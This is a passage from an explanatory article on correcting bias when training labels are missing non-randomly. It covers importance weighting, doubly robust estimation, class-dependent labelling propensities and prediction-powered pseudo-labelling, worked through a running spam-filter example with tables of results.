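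They also trained networks until they fitted every training example, on cats and dogs in a ratio of 10 to 1 and on a small sample of celebrity photographs. With weights, the new loss beat the standard one by up to 9% in accuracy on balanced test sets. However, the theorem uses the cube of the correct importance weights, and the experiments worked better with powers of 1.5 and 2 than with the correct weights themselves. A team would have to tune that power on data that represents the target distribution, which it lacks. Stopping training early is simpler and also helped both losses.

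Later work mostly supports the original finding. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, also found that weights matter mainly early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had made similar progress on all the distinctions by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weights change the order of learning but not the final solution.

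Recent methods also estimate the weights during training. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results so far for weighting in deep networks. Its method needs much less computation than earlier versions, which repeated kernel mean matching for every mini-batch. The weights allow features and classes to shift together. Without further assumptions, estimating such weights requires some correct labels from the target distribution.

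### Combining weights with predictions

Doubly robust estimation combines the weights with a model's predictions, so that one can make up for errors in the other. To estimate the share of spam, for example, it averages the following over all messages:

prediction + (S / propensity) × (label − prediction)

For an unlabelled message, S is 0 and only the prediction counts. A labelled message also contributes the weighted error of its prediction. These errors correct the average if the propensities are right, even when the predictions are poor. If the predicted probabilities are right, the errors cancel out and the propensities don't matter. The estimate is therefore consistent (it approaches the true value as data accumulate) if either the propensities or the predicted probabilities are right.

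For example, under the attachment rule, suppose the model correctly predicts 30% spam for messages with attachments and 5% for the rest, but the provider wrongly assumes that every message had the same chance of being labelled. The estimate is still the correct 7.5%, because the prediction errors average zero within each group.

This guarantee relies on labels being missing at random. The table shows the same formula applied to the 1,000 identical messages, with the wrong propensity of 0.095 for every message.

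| Predicted spam probability | Propensities | Estimated spam |
|---|---|---|
| 53% (wrong) | Right | 100 |
| 10% (right) | Wrong | 526 |

Correct predictions don't help in the second row. More than half of the labelled messages are spam, so the formula raises the correct 10% to 53%. Sportisse and colleagues make a related point about CADR, the method that also used class-aware thresholds. Its proof of double robustness assumes that the model predicts every class correctly when the propensities are wrong. They call this a strong assumption, and a filter that met it would need no correction.

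### Assuming that only the class matters

To estimate labelling propensities that depend on the class, the provider has to make an assumption that limits how they vary. Sportisse and colleagues assume that labelling depends only on the class, so labelled spam looks like unlabelled spam.

This makes it possible to infer the class proportions from the features. Suppose that 60% of the labelled spam contains a link, compared with 10% of the labelled legitimate mail, and that 15% of all 1,000 messages do. If π is the share of spam, then

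0.6 × π + 0.1 × (1 − π) = 0.15

so π is 10%. There are 100 spam messages, of which 50 have labels, and the propensity for spam is 0.5. If links were equally common in both classes, every value of π would fit, as happened with the identical messages.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption. If recipients are more likely to report spam that contains a link, so that 90% of the labelled spam has one, the same equation gives 6.25% instead of 10%, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

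In practice, the method of Sportisse and colleagues estimates how common each class is by averaging the model's predictions over all examples. It then divides the number of labelled examples in each class by the estimated total number in that class. This gives the class's propensity, the estimated chance that one of its examples is labelled, which is updated as training continues. The method uses unlabelled examples in an extra loss term. If the propensities are right, this term averages to zero, so it can make training more efficient without biasing it. The table shows accuracy with this version of the method.

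| Dataset | Ordinary pseudo-labels | CADR | Estimated propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93.0% | 89.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 91.1% | 91.9% |
| Skin conditions | 57.7% | 49.4% | 65.8% |
| Lung nodules | 84.9% | 80.3% | 85.2% |

The improvement was only one or two percentage points on the first two datasets, where the classes with the most labels were the rarest in the pool, but eight on skin conditions. There, a hypothetical doctor had labelled 70 images of each of seven conditions, although 71% of all images showed ordinary moles. The method detected that moles were badly under-labelled, while CADR treated all the classes as equally labelled. Still, if moles are as common in the test images, always answering "mole" would be about 71% accurate, better than any method in the table.

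The lung test was meant to imitate doctors who label obvious nodules and skip subtle ones. But Sportisse and colleagues used subtlety only to set an average labelling rate for each class, so within a class the labelled nodules were no more obvious than the unlabelled ones. The test therefore satisfied the method's main assumption, which a real preference for obvious cases would violate.

They also tried their statistical test for uneven labelling on the skin images. It rejected the hypothesis of random labelling in all ten runs with uneven labels (p < 0.0001 in each), and its average p-value was 0.68 when the labels were random. A provider could use the test to detect uneven labelling of this kind, but it relies on the same assumption as the correction.

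*Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite* (Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori, 2026) avoids the usual assumption that classes form separate clusters. If an email provider knows what proportion of mail is spam, it can estimate the loss on legitimate mail by subtracting spam's contribution from the loss over all mail. The method combines such estimates to reduce random error, and the reduction is largest when label counts are out of proportion to the true class sizes. But it needs the class proportions and a random sample within each class, so it would not correct for analysts who label only one kind of spam.

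### When the gaps in the labels help

Missing labels are not always damage to repair. Wang, Wu and McLachlan assume that labels are missing at random, but more often where the classes overlap, so the gaps help to locate the boundary. They break down the information that a model then has:

information = complete labels − loss from missing labels + information in the pattern of missing labels

They compare this with random labelling that leaves the same share of labels missing. In an example with two overlapping groups and half the labels missing, they report about three times as much information on how far apart the groups are as random labelling gives. That figure seems too high, because it relies on a value of 0.41 for the part of the information that depends on labels, while complete data contain only 0.25 in total. Their own formula gives about 0.14, which reduces the advantage to roughly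 one and a half times, still a useful gain for the same number of labels. In their simulations, the gain was largest when the classes overlapped moderately and not too many labels were missing.

Wang, Wu and McLachlan's medical example uses 76 colonoscopy videos, each with four numerical features. Seven doctors had judged whether each patient's lesion needed removal. The researchers treated a video as labelled only if all seven doctors agreed, which left 35 labelled videos, and took the labels from the tissue analysis. Over 200 random splits into training and test data, their best model had an average error rate of 13.3%, compared with 17.8% for a model that used the tissue results for every training video.

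The model with fewer labels did better, but the evidence is weak. Each test set contained only about eight videos, and the researchers did not train a model on 35 randomly chosen labels, which would have been the fair comparison. The doctors agreed unanimously on 31 of the 55 lesions that needed removal but on only 4 of the 21 others. They also saw much more than the four features. If they agreed because of something the features don't capture, the labels are missing not at random, and the method's main assumption fails.

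### Using trusted labels to correct pseudo-labels

Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, use correct labels to measure how wrong the pseudo-labels are. A fixed "teacher" model labels both the pool and the labelled set, and a second model trains on

loss = loss on true labels + λ × (loss on the pool's pseudo-labels − loss on the labelled set's pseudo-labels)

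If the teacher makes the same mistakes in both sets, those mistakes cancel in the brackets. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the pool counts. The training program adjusts λ during training so that the pool counts less when the teacher is poor.

In one experiment, models estimated people's ages from photographs, using about 700 labelled and 16,500 unlabelled faces. The teacher model, which produced the pseudo-labels, was trained on few faces of people under 30. Ordinary pseudo-labelling did worse than training on the 700 labels alone, because the teacher's mistakes outnumbered the correct labels. The method that corrected for the non-random selection did better than both.

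But the mistakes cancel only if the labelled set and the pool come from the same distribution, which Shoham and colleagues name as a key limitation. In the example of 1,000 identical messages, the teacher gives every message the same prediction, so the term in brackets is zero. The estimated spam rate is then 53%, the rate in the supposedly trusted labels, whatever the value of λ and even if the teacher correctly predicted 10%.

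The method is safer when labels are missing at random. Under the attachment rule, a correct teacher and a λ of 1 would lower the estimated spam rate from 28% in the labelled set to the true 7.5%. If the teacher were inaccurate, the provider would also need to weight the labelled messages, which Shoham and colleagues suggest for future work.

### What would random labels buy?

The provider can label some messages at random instead of modelling the selection. It then knows their propensities because it set them. The table compares ways of using 95 labels to estimate the share of spam among the 1,000 identical messages, which is actually 10%. The last column gives the standard error, the typical size of the random error.

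| Labels | Estimates centre on | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Reported messages, correct weights | 10% | 1.6 points |
| Random messages | 10% | 2.9 points |
| Reported messages, spam propensity assumed to be 0.25 instead of 0.5 | 18% | 2.7 points |
| Reported messages, no weights | 53% | 4.2 points |

With the correct weights, reported messages are better than random ones because they include more spam. But a wrong guess about one propensity moves the estimate by 8 points, far more than the gain in precision. Random labels are therefore safer unless the provider has good evidence about how people report spam.

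The provider can also combine the two. Suppose it adds 1,000 random labels to the 100 in the "calendar" example. About 50 of the random messages contain the word, and nearly all of those are legitimate. If the provider pools all the labels without weighting them, 49% of the labelled messages with "calendar" are still spam, so the false rule remains, though weaker. The provider therefore still needs weights, which it can now calculate. Every message had at least a 1% chance of being labelled, so no weight is above 100. After weighting, the estimated spam rate is about 1% whether or not a message contains the word, so "calendar" no longer predicts spam.

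Only about ten of the random messages are spam, yet they have to represent the 950 that the analysts missed. They are enough to show that "calendar" is a poor rule, but too few to teach a filter what other spam looks like. Adding random examples was not enough in Silcock and Löwe's hate speech experiment either.

A small random sample may be more useful for estimating the selection process. Finding ten spam messages in a sample of 1,000 puts the prevalence between about 0.5% and 1.8%, which gives a rough propensity for a method that assumes labelling depends only on the class. The provider can also compare those ten with the spam that analysts found. If almost none of the ten contain "calendar", the assumption is wrong, and so is any correction based on it.

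For training, the provider could use the random sample to find which kinds of spam its searches miss, then search for more examples of each. However, a small spam campaign may not appear in the sample.
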